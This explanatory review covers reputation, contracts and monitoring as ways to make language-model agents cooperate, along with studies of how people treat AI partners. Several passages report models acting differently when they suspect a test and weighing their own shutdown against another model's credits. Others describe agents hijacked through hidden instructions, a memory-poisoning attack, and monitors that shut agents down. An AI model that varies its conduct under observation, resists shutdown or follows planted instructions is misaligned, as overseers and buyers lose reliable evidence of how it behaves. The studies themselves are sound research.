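|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

All eight models gave more with gossip. To test whether the agents were responding to the value of a good reputation, Zhu and colleagues then varied the discount factor, which is how much the agents were supposed to care about later rounds. In theory, giving can be worthwhile for a selfish agent in this game if the discount factor is at least c/b, or 0.2. With gossip, o4-mini gave 98% of the time at a discount factor of 0.99 and 97% at 0.5, but only 1% at 0.1. GPT-4o Mini gave at least 99% of the time at all three values, regardless of the incentive. Kimi-K2-Instruct, another reasoning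 model, was less strategic than o4-mini and still gave 52% of the time at 0.1.

The agents also used gossip to avoid bad partners. They gave less and less to an agent that always defected and never gossiped. With most of the models, two defectors that praised each other and falsely accused the rest earned less than the ordinary agents.

Replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents knew in advance which number was good. The Q-learning agents of Anastassacos and colleagues had the same difficulty with labels. Some models did worse with numbers than with messages even when they knew what the numbers meant. Zhu and colleagues also found that explaining the game's equilibrium in the prompt helped some weaker models, which suggests that some agents could not work out the value of a good reputation on their own.

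### Reputation compared with contracts and mediators

A marketplace could use tools other than reputation to make agents cooperate, so it matters whether reputation works better. In the most direct comparison so far, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four mechanisms on the same models and games.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points, and gave the moves neutral labels so that it would be less likely to repeat a memorised strategy. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total, under these mechanisms:

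- With repetition, an agent keeps the same partners and sees what happened in the last three rounds.
- With reputation, an agent gets new partners each round and sees their last three rounds. A longer version of the record also covers their former partners, those agents' former partners, and so on.
- With mediation, an agent can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator's plan is public, and might be to cooperate if everyone delegates and to defect otherwise.
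- With contracts, agents agree on payments between them that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a plan and the group voted on which to use. The repetition and reputation games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, or five rounds on average. To avoid random variation in length, Tewolde and colleagues always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight. They scaled the results so that 0 is the agents' payoff if everyone defects and 1 is their payoff if everyone cooperates.

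| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Both kinds of reputation did better than no mechanism but worse than every other mechanism. The longer record scored lower than the shorter one, but their margins of error overlap, so that difference is less certain.

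Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Repetition, mediation and contracts then all scored at least 0.99. The method doesn't work for games in which partners change every round, so nobody knows whether reputation would have improved as much.

### Why similar guarantees gave different results

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can make cooperation an equilibrium in these games, provided that repeated and reputation-based games are likely enough to continue. Their guarantee is weaker for the shorter reputation record. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3. Over an average of five rounds, an agent that always cooperates with cooperative partners gets 10 points. If it defects in the first round and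 every later partner punishes it, it gets 3 points and then 1 in each of the other four rounds. That total of 7 gives a selfish agent good reason to protect its reputation.

But this is true only if later partners act on the record, and universal defection remains an equilibrium here too. A contract can remove the need to predict what others will do. If a lone defector has to give its partner 2 points, for example, it ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and its partner gets 2 instead of 0. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

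Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can understand and act on them. A contract states the new payoffs, while under a reputation system an agent must interpret another player's history and guess how strangers will interpret its own. The agents' written reasoning supports this explanation, since it mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of cases under reputation, far more often than under the other mechanisms.

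The agents also punished bad records more reliably than they rewarded good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Partners lacked a history only in the first round, so this could mean that a good record did not increase the agents' trust, or just that the agents became less cooperative as the game went on.

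The shorter record didn't show whether the partner an agent refused to cooperate with had a bad record, so punishment could also have spread defection, as it does under image scoring. The longer record did show this, but it didn't raise the score. Tewolde points out that the agents had no way to agree on a rule for judging these histories. He also stresses that CoopEval tested one or two versions of each mechanism, and that others could produce a different ranking.

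These results are hard to reconcile with those of the earlier experiments. More history helped Vallinder and Hughes's agents but seems to have hurt CoopEval's. The public messages used by Zhu and colleagues worked much better than either of CoopEval's records, perhaps because a message such as "this agent is selfish" contains a verdict as well as a fact. However, the agents in each of Zhu and colleagues' groups all ran on the same model, and recipients gained five times what givers gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding a published verdict to CoopEval's records, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the verdict matters.

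### Telling an agent that others will see its choice

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) told agents that their own choices would become part of a history, rather than showing them one. The October 2026 study used GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1.

Each model's prompt described it as running on a platform where it earned credits by completing tasks. It had to pay 10 credits per round for upkeep, and the platform would shut it down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose once between two packages of work for itself and another model.

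In one test, the model chose between letting the other model earn 40 credits and taking a different amount for itself. Perrault and Wilder varied that amount to find where the model was equally likely to choose either option, which showed how much it valued the other's credits. In other tests, the model decided whether to give one model extra credits if that meant shutting down the other, or which of them should get the tasks that the deciding model preferred.

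In the baseline version, models were told that the other model wouldn't learn about their choice. In the public version, they were told that all models' choices were visible, including to future partners. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits more highly in the public version and gave up more of its preferred work, routine data annotation. However, it was no more willing to accept its own shutdown for the other's benefit, and no less willing to let the other be shut down. GLM 5.3 also gave more credits and preferred tasks to models described as less closely related to it.

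Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous in the baseline version. It valued nearly every other model's credits as much as its own, and usually accepted its own shutdown to keep the other model running. The main exception was a model that had mostly spent its spare resources on video games. Fable was more willing to let the platform shut that model down. Making choices public generally had little effect. The result on accepting its own shutdown for a "continuation" of itself is very uncertain, because Fable refused to answer 43 of the 48 public-version questions about it.

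Perrault and Wilder argue that publicity changes what a model can gain from cooperating later, but not how much it cares about the other model. They therefore take the changes in GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 as evidence of self-interested reasoning, and see Fable's generosity as mostly unrelated to any future reward. This inference holds only if the words "publicly visible" affect a model solely through its expected rewards. The words could also prompt it to imitate people, who often behave better in public. Where Fable already cooperated almost every time, publicity could hardly have made it more cooperative.

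### What the partner is called

Perrault and Wilder also varied whether the prompt described the other model as the deciding model's "own continuation" or as a "fork" of it. Under both descriptions, the other model had the same weights and the same context, including the present choice, so the practical situation was identical.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave up much more for another model when that model was called a "continuation" than when it was called a "fork". In one choice, GPT-5.6 Sol had 9 credits left and could either earn 1 more and stay running, or let the other model earn 10,000 and be shut down itself. It often chose shutdown for a continuation, but almost never for a fork. It also gave up preferred tasks for a continuation about half the time, and less often for a fork. However, it valued credits for both as highly as its own, so a test using only credits would not have shown this difference.

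Deterring an agent through its reputation is complicated because a later instance will be the one to benefit from its good name. If an agent cares about a later instance described as its "continuation" but not one described as its "fork", its reason to stay honest could depend on which word the operator uses.

Perrault and Wilder warn against generalising from these results. They think current models don't have stable dispositions of this kind, and that framing the task differently can dramatically change what the models do. The setting was also obviously artificial. They present the experiment mainly as a method for studying future models, which developers may train to have more consistent attitudes towards themselves and others.

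### Calculation, imitation or a suspected test

An agent that cooperates when others can see its choices may do so because it expects to benefit from a good reputation, because it is imitating how people behave in public, or because it suspects a test. These explanations lead to different predictions about an agent like the one that sells cameras for Shop 17.

| Explanation | What should change the agent's behaviour | Prediction for the deployed seller |
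|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The chance of being caught and the value of future sales | Delivers while its name is worth more than the camera, but may cheat before the shop closes |
| Imitation of human norms | Wording and social cues, such as a public profile | May deliver even on the last sale, but new instructions could change its conduct |
| Suspected test | Signs of an evaluation, and beliefs about what it rewards | May behave differently with real customers than it did in tests |

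The best evidence that agents calculate their own interest is that o4-mini stopped giving once later rounds mattered too little to make giving worthwhile. In CoopEval, the agents mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and the other players' likely strategies, and almost never by social norms. But in games with reputation, they cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, whereas a selfish agent that calculated correctly would cooperate less.

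Imitation would explain why GPT-4o Mini gave almost every time, however little the future was supposed to matter. It could also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol treated a "continuation" and a "fork" differently, since people care about their own future in a way they don't care about a copy. The agents' stated reasons can't rule this out. Perrault and Wilder found that in several tests, publicity changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choices even though the summaries of its reasoning rarely mentioned reputation or reciprocity as a motive. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the change came from responses that did mention such a motive.

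A seller agent that imitates people might not cheat even when no buyer would ever find out. But if its operator told it to act like a ruthless trader, it could imitate one instead. The adversarial runs of BazaarBench fit this explanation, though an agent that was calculating rather than imitating might also have followed those instructions.

Perrault and Wilder looked for signs that models suspected a test by counting how often the models' reasoning or stated rationale referred to an evaluation or simulation. GLM 5.3 made such references in 19% of baseline responses and 27% of public ones, Fable in 4% and 5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4 of 400 responses across all versions. These are minimum estimates, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Even when told outright in the prompt that this was an evaluation, GLM 5.3 mentioned it only 46% of the time.

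A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily become more generous. When the prompt announced an evaluation and said that the model's reward would be the credits it accumulated, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative, and Fable began to value credits for its copies more than credits for other models. If agents act on what they think an evaluator wants, a seller that passes an honesty test could still cheat when it believes that only profit counts. But the seller might also see a visible rating system as a permanent test and stay honest.

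More than one explanation could be true, even for the same model. A marketplace could test them separately by changing one condition at a time. It could tell some sellers that their ratings will expire after the next sale, which should tempt a calculating agent to cheat but matter less to an imitating one. It could reword the notice that ratings are public without changing who can see the ratings, which should make no difference to a calculating agent. It could also compare how reliably a seller delivers on real customers' orders and on obvious test orders. If the seller is equally reliable on both, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on suspecting a test.

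## Whether a language-model agent can carry a reputation

In experiments, some language models behave better when others can see a record of what they did. Hu and colleagues argue that this won't carry over to open markets. They consider reputation "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents because it needs a lasting subject that remembers and has something to lose, and no scoring formula can supply one. They also think ratings would do harm, because users would trust highly rated agents with more important tasks, and people would blame a score instead of a company that regulators could reach.

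### Eight conditions for a reputation

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. An agent acts, and others judge the act and reward or punish the agent. Those judgments form a reputation, which determines who will give the agent its next job. Hu and colleagues draw on biology, game theory and economics to list eight conditions the loop needs.

| Condition | What it requires | Why they think language-model agents fail it |
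|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party that earned the ratings is the one trading now | An operator can change every part behind the name |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | New instructions or a long conversation can change how an agent acts |
| Iteration | The same party returns for more dealings | A different configuration may turn up next time |
| Memory | The party and its community remember what happened | A sanction leaves no trace in the model, and others can edit its stored memory |
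| Observability | Others can see or reliably report what the party does | An agent may behave well only during tests |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing a good name is costly to the party | Nothing in the agent suffers when its reputation falls |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | A fresh instance costs almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others behave better after seeing someone punished | Each agent knows only what is in its own context |

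Memory is the least obvious of these, since many agents store notes about past dealings. But these notes are kept in a database outside the model, whose weights stay fixed after training. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson is lost when the operator clears the context.

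Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to duplicate. Their title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory. Courts have variously held each personality responsible, treated the personalities as symptoms, and held the body responsible. Hu and colleagues think AI agents are a harder case because they don't even share a body. But courts that hold the body responsible are choosing what stays the same while the personalities change, and for an AI agent that is usually the operator.

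### Three ways to launder a record

Hu and colleagues use "laundering" for tricks that separate a record from the conduct that earned it. In config-swap laundering, the operator changes the agent but keeps its name, as with the seller that still scored 0.89 after its new, cheaper model had failed ten deals in a row. This can happen without dishonesty because cloud providers update models without notice, so Harbour Agents might not know that Shop 17's agent had changed.

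Clean-slate laundering is the whitewashing described earlier: the operator deletes an agent with a bad record and starts a new one.

Fork laundering means copying a trusted agent. An outsider can imitate a model without its weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, then alter the copy and run it under a new name. Hu and colleagues say the copy inherits credibility because it behaves like the original. But a buyer who looks up the copy's name will find no ratings, so copying alone gains little. Copying becomes more dangerous if a platform gives new agents a higher starting score for resembling established ones, as in the example where Harbour Agents' new shop began with a score of 0.98. Such a platform would have to check who runs a new agent as well as how it behaves.

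A good record can also make an agent a target. An attacker who hijacks a trusted agent with hidden instructions can use its name to reach people and other agents that would have ignored a stranger.

### What the measurements show

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, tried to measure how stable an agent's identity is. Hu and colleagues call this the strongest empirical evidence that agents can't keep a stable identity. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the same model wrote the agent's profile and helped to evaluate its answers. There were five scores:

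- Identifiability is how often the agent's description of itself matches its profile.
- Continuity is how well it recalls facts from earlier in a session.
- Consistency is how often it gives the same answer to reworded questions.
- Persistence is how closely its account of its identity and goals matches from one session to the next.
- Recovery is how far it returns to its original state after a misleading instruction and a correction.

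The scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the published table for the five experiments contains only zeros and ones. Identifiability was 0 in all five. Consistency was 1 in four experiments, continuity and persistence in three, and recovery in one.

Hu and colleagues treat the zeros for identifiability as direct confirmation that agents lack persistent identity and behavioural continuity. Perrier and Bennett write, more cautiously, that the result doesn't mean a total lack of identity and that a less strict measure could be used. An answer counts only if it comes close enough to a reference text, so an agent could describe itself sensibly in other words and still score 0. The experiment designed to test consistency, in which the agent scored 0, may have had a similar problem. Its sample question asks for the capital of France in two different ways. GPT-4o mini probably didn't name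 two different cities, so the score may reflect differences in wording.

Even a perfect measure of how well an agent describes itself would do little to predict whether it delivers what it sells. An agent that gets its own name wrong can still ship a camera. Perrier and Bennett found that agents with poor identifiability sometimes planned well when they had suitable tools.

Hu and colleagues also cite studies of how much behaviour can vary. In one, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. In another, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their usual character about seven times faster. An attack that planted false memories in agents' stored memory had a 98.2% success rate. These results are good reasons to worry about an agent that talks to strangers, but they don't show how often a shop's agent with fixed instructions goes wrong. Nor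 does a theorem Hu and colleagues cite, that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. A buyer wants to know how often real customers' messages trigger bad behaviour, and the agent's delivery record is evidence of that.

Hu and colleagues also overstate two theoretical results. They write that cooperation collapses when names are free, but in the earlier example from Friedman and Resnick's model, free names reduced the total payoff by only about 5%. They also write that no reputation function for agents can resist fake identities, but Cheng and Friedman's proof covers only symmetric functions, and scores that start from a trusted party can avoid the problem. They state both results more accurately elsewhere in the paper.

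### Using a record to choose a partner

A buyer can use a seller's record even if the seller doesn't care about it, just as a buyer can use the failure rates of batteries. Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish trust, which concerns a party's intentions and commitments, from reliance, which requires only regular behaviour. They think trust in agents is impossible, but say only that configuration changes, shifting personas and detachable memory "degrade" reliance. The size of this effect depends on how often agents change and which agents change.

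Suppose one seller has delivered in 98% of its sales and another in 80%, and that either operator may have secretly switched to a configuration that delivers in 60%. The buyer can then expect these delivery rates:

| Chance of a secret switch | Seller with the 98% record | Seller with the 80% record |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for both | 96% | 79% |
| 50% for both | 79% | 70% |
| 50% for the first, none for the second | 79% | 80% |

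If both sellers are equally likely to have changed, the record becomes less informative but still favours the better seller. It misleads the buyer only when operators are much more likely to switch their best-rated agents than their others. They might do so deliberately, because a cheat can make more money from a good name. Agents' scores would be systematically misleading and not just noisy, as Hu and colleagues claim, in a market where many operators cheat this way and buyers can't detect it. The fact that agents can change isn't enough to establish that claim.

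### Does a sanction have to hurt?

Deterrence is a harder case, because it requires the agent to respond to the threat of a bad record. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent can't. They cite brain research in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain, and they argue that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's four justifications for punishment all fail for agents. In their view, deterrence fails because an agent carries no fear from one session to the next, and retribution fails because it can't suffer. Incapacitation fails because an identical copy can start seconds after the agent is deleted. Rehabilitation fails because, although operators can retrain an agent, Hu and colleagues don't count retraining as moral growth.

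Arbel and colleagues disagree about deterrence. They think a sanction can deter an agent as long as it interferes with the agent's goals and the agent knows about it when deciding what to do. They note that even bacteria change direction in response to nutrients and toxins. On this view, an agent doesn't need to remember its last punishment, because its operator can include the rules about ratings in its instructions at the start of every session. The experiment in which o4-mini stopped giving once future rounds mattered too little supports this view, since the model adjusted to the incentive without any change to its weights, but GPT-4o Mini ignored the same incentive.

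A marketplace doesn't need all four justifications. Buyers who want cameras don't need a seller to suffer, or its improvement to count as moral growth. Incapacitation may even be easier with software than with people, despite Hu and colleagues' objection that "one cannot incapacitate a pattern". A market that can verify configurations could refuse every copy of a faulty one at once.

### Holding someone else responsible

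Even if the agent doesn't respond to a bad record, its operator or developer might. Harbour Agents loses business when its shops fail to deliver, and it can fix the software. Hu and colleagues agree that this incentive works for today's services with identifiable operators, but they expect it to become less effective in two stages.

When agents delegate work to other agents, the human at the start of the chain may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they barely understood or controlled. Suppose Shop 17's agent hires a courier agent, which hires a route-planning agent, which relies on a faulty map from a fourth company, and the camera gets lost. The shop's owner couldn't have inspected the map, but if the complaint counts only against her, the map company loses nothing. If all four parties share the blame equally, the map company bears only a quarter of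 it.

Businesses with human suppliers face a similar problem, and one answer is for each party to keep a record of only the suppliers it hires. If a delivery goes wrong, the buyer blames the shop, the shop stops using the courier, and the courier finds another route planner. This fails when a supplier is anonymous or disappears after the job, which is more likely with AI agents.

In the second stage, there is no human to hold responsible. Another agent may have created the agent, or its owner may have abandoned it while it was still running. Hu and colleagues also point to agents on blockchains that reproduce and control their own funds. They say the web is moving towards long chains and agents without principals, but they don't estimate how many agents without principals exist. Nobody would be punished for such an agent's misconduct, but other traders could still refuse to deal with it or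 demand a deposit first. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

Companies also lack bodies, and they keep their reputations while their staff changes. Hu and colleagues reply that every company has human bodies behind it: shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. But the shareholders who lose money needn't be the people who misbehaved, so an AI agent whose owner loses money could carry a reputation in much the same way. A company's service last year is some guide to its service this year because it rarely replaces all its staff overnight, whereas an operator can replace a whole agent between two sales.

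### Resetting the record when the agent changes

A market that can detect a change in an agent's configuration could reset the agent's record when one occurs. Hu and colleagues propose that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory should trigger a new evaluation and a "reputation reset". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that reputation can't apply to these agents, because a reset is useful only if the record was informative before the change.

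A full reset would also help cheats, because a trivial edit would give an agent with a bad record a newcomer's score. A safer rule would discount only the successes. If each old success counted as half after a change, a seller with 90 successes and 10 failures would drop from 0.89 to 0.81. A seller with 2 successes and 8 failures would drop from 0.25 to 0.18, whereas a full reset would raise it to 0.5. But an operator who fixes a fault would lose points too, and might put off the repair. The market could let the new version earn back the lost points by passing a test.

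More stable models would need fewer resets, but Hu and colleagues argue that while better training may steady an agent's persona, it can't stop an operator from swapping the agent's parts or copying it. They also doubt that models that keep learning after release would solve the problem. Such a model could remember its sanctions, but learning would keep changing its behaviour.

### Creating an owner who can be sued

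Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to ensure that there is always an owner to hold responsible. A person would enter the company in a public register and give its master key to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other agents, as Maya's purchasing agent did with its payment sub-agent. The law would treat anything an agent did with a valid permission as the A-corp's own act, so the company couldn't blame a rogue sub-agent. Investigators could trace the permissions back to the A-corp and its owner.

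Fining the company also spares a court from working out which agent deserves the penalty. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter her. If both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to protect Betty, and only punishing both will work. Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair of twins, and a court would struggle to tell which. But all the agents in an A-corp depend on the same money and computing power, so a fine affects them all.

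An A-corp's owner would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make the owner pay more if they had given the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register, but it could leave victims unpaid. If an A-corp with $500 in assets took $200 in advance from each of 25 buyers, delivered nothing and spent the $5,000, the buyers would have only $500 to share unless a court held the owner liable. A buyer would therefore need to know how much money an A-corp has as well as how it has behaved.

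In principle, an A-corp would meet several of the eight conditions. Its identity would outlast the agents inside it, setting up a new one would cost money, and it would have assets to lose. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect A-corps to build reputations. Hu and colleagues call the proposal a constructive complement to their own argument, but object that it changes who is liable without making the agent itself answerable to its reputation. A buyer may not mind, as long as someone has a reason to prevent cheating. The lack of behavioural continuity is a bigger problem, because an A-corp's manager could replace every model it uses and keep the company's name. If the new models are bad, the company may eventually fail, but its customers could lose money first.

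Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car never chose to deal with the car's owner, agents may present forged credentials, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check that they have, perhaps at first only in high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. The register doesn't exist yet, and they expect it to need international coordination eventually.

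### Constraints and monitoring in advance

Hu and colleagues instead ask which constraints could make reputation unnecessary. They want to bind an agent's identity to its configuration and have software compare the agent's actions with its declared behaviour as it works. If the agent departs from that behaviour, the system would restrict it, isolate it or shut it down without waiting for complaints.

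Such a system could have stopped Shop 17 from taking payment for a camera it had already sold. The buyer would have kept the $200, whereas a bad rating could only have warned the next buyer. This kind of constraint also works on agents that have no history, no owner and no interest in a good reputation.

But someone has to write each rule in advance, and the software has to be able to check whether it was followed. A program can compare a sale with a stock list, but it can't easily tell whether a security audit was thorough. Customers may discover only later that an audit was poor, and other buyers can learn from their experience only if someone keeps a record.

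Monitoring also affects users' privacy. Hu and colleagues argue that agents have no relevant privacy interests, and that monitors would check whether an agent complies with its declared behaviour, not the content of people's dealings. But it may be hard to check compliance without seeing that content. To confirm that an agent booked the right flight, for example, a monitor has to know where the user wants to go.

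Constraints and monitoring could also make reputations more reliable. Buyers who can verify a seller's configuration know which past sales are relevant, and a monitor's log may be harder to fake than a customer's rating. Hu and colleagues say that the reputation system RepuNet succeeded because its agents had persistent identities and stable configurations and faced no adversaries. A market with verified configurations and liable owners would recreate some of those conditions. Hu and colleagues also note that insurers lack the actuarial methods to cover AI agents. To set a premium, an insurer would need to know how often agents with a given configuration and operator had failed.

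## Reputation between humans and AI agents

People also have to decide how to treat AI agents. They would usually learn from an agent ID that the other party is an AI, and knowing this can change how they behave.

### How people treat a partner they know is a machine

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured how much disclosing that a partner is a bot reduces cooperation. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. About half played with another person and half with a bot running S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, so they could separate the effect of the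 partner's behaviour from the effect of what players were told.

Players cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. The bots did better mainly because they kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between humans declined. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which eliminated the bots' advantage.

Whether a partner was labelled a bot or a human made no significant difference in the first round. In the next two rounds, people were less willing to cooperate with a supposed bot, whatever it had done so far, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human didn't help either. The bots' algorithm, S++, lowers its expectations when a partner defects and then does less to establish cooperation. Its expectations fell furthest when people knew they were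 playing with a bot.

People might cooperate less with machines because they distrust them or because they don't mind exploiting them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger et al., 2021) tested both explanations with games that each person played once, against either a human or an AI agent that imitated human choices. In the Trust game, the truster can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the responder decide. The responder can give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the truster with nothing.

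| Game and role | Cooperation with a human | Cooperation with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, truster | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, responder | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

In all these games, people expected AI agents to cooperate about as often as humans, so distrust doesn't explain why they cooperated less with AI agents. The gap was largest among responders, who knew that their partner had already trusted them and that they could profit by betraying that trust. In the Stag Hunt, where players earn fewer points if they betray a cooperative partner, the gap wasn't statistically significant. People also felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI agents.

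These results give operators a reason to make their agents less trusting. If responders cooperate 34% of the time, an agent that trusts them earns 24 points on average, less than the 30 it could get by ending the game. A human truster, whose responders cooperate 75% of the time, earns about 53.

The pattern isn't universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier study. They had predicted that people in Japan would exploit AI agents too, but the Japanese participants cooperated as much with AI agents as with humans and felt the same about exploiting either. The Japanese data are from the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since.

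Studies with language models have found a similar penalty. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. The study had 3,552 participants (University of Bremen, 2025). The decisions affected other people, so the penalty for using an AI can fall on a human. People who were unsure whether they faced a human or an AI did not react this way. A platform might therefore avoid the penalty by saying only that some sellers are AI agents, but buyers would learn less.

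Other work also suggests that people don't expect AI agents to be selfish. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a laboratory experiment in which, according to the study's title, people expect "rationality and cooperation" from language-model opponents. Labelling an agent as human or AI also matters outside economic games. Kleinert's *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026) reports that the AI outperformed humans only when the researchers labelled it as human.

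### Whether experience or a good record removes the penalty

People can overcome their initial reluctance to choose an AI if doing so earns them more. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues gave "selectors" 10 points per round to keep or invest in one of two candidates. The researchers tripled the investment, and the chosen candidate returned an amount it had decided on beforehand. Before choosing, selectors could ask each candidate a question. Some candidates were people and others were GPT-4o bots, which were given a persona and the rules but no advice on strategy.

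In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the people 11.4. But the selectors didn't know that bots were taking part, and they chose humans and bots about equally often. The bots' messages were about two and a half times as long as people's, so selectors could have learned to tell them apart. Instead, they credited humans with the bots' generosity. By the last round, they expected human candidates to return 13.7 points, but those candidates returned 9.7.

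In a second experiment, some groups saw a label on each candidate. Selectors avoided the bots at first, but over ten rounds the bots overtook their human competitors. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern from a larger set of three experiments with 975 people.

People recovered from their bias in Jiang's study but not in the 2019 study. One likely reason is that Jiang's selectors earned more by choosing a trustworthy bot and had no way to exploit it, whereas players in the 2019 Prisoner's Dilemma could exploit a cooperative bot. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 players who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more.

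Jiang's selectors saw the candidates only as A and B, so they learned about bots in general and not about any particular bot. They would need a record for each bot to avoid one that cheats, because its behavior would otherwise be averaged with that of other bots, as happens when a record covers a whole model version.

People in the games run by Ishowo-Oloko, Karpus and Jiang couldn't see how a particular agent had treated earlier partners, so the results don't show whether a visible good record would offset the penalty for being an AI. Researchers could test this by varying the label and the record separately.

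Whether a good reputation helps an AI agent probably depends on which side has to trust the other. It should help an AI seller whose buyers worry that their purchase won't arrive. It may do little for an agent that has to trust a human, because participants in Karpus's study already expected AI agents to cooperate and exploited them anyway. A reputation for being trusting could even attract people who want to exploit the agent.

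An agent deciding whether to trust a person needs a record of how that person has behaved. A responder who betrays the truster gains 30 points. But if the next truster hears about it and ends the game at once, the responder gets 30 points instead of the 70 from cooperating, and so loses 40. The platform would have to keep records on people as well as agents, which creates privacy risks.

Hiding the AI label would avoid the penalty without requiring any record, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that people couldn't consent to it case by case, because a machine can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. People would have to accept such deception as a general policy. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted in Nature Middle East's report on the study (2019), favours a right to know in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or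 psychological harm. Even the narrower version would cover someone about to send $200 to a stranger.

### How agents could make people more cooperative

AI agents could also change how people treat each other. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025) cites a model by Pires and Santos in which, according to its title, artificial agents help humans cooperate through indirect reciprocity. The donation game shows how this could work and how many agents it might take.

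Suppose that nobody in a market considers reputations, so a good name is worth nothing. An operator then adds agents that help only those with a good name. If these agents make up a share *a* of everyone's potential helpers, a good name brings an extra benefit of *a* × *b* on average. Under simple standing or stern judging, a person keeps a good name by helping a good recipient at a cost of *c*. Helping therefore pays when

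*a* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, more than a third of potential helpers have to be such agents. If people who act on reputations already make up a quarter, agents making up another 9% are enough. This threshold fits the simulations by Anastassacos and colleagues, where learning agents switched to cooperation when the share of fixed agents was exactly *c*/*b*, although the learners followed different rules and the match may be partly luck. Each person who starts to consider reputations also makes a good reputation more valuable for everyone else, so cooperation can spread quickly once it starts.

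The agents' strategy matters as much as their number. Agents that help everyone, or only other agents, give people no reason to earn a good reputation.

The rule for assessing reputations also matters. Under a rule called shunning, anyone who deals with a party that has a bad reputation gets one too, whether they help or refuse. In a market full of defectors, the agents would soon have bad reputations and would stop helping one another.

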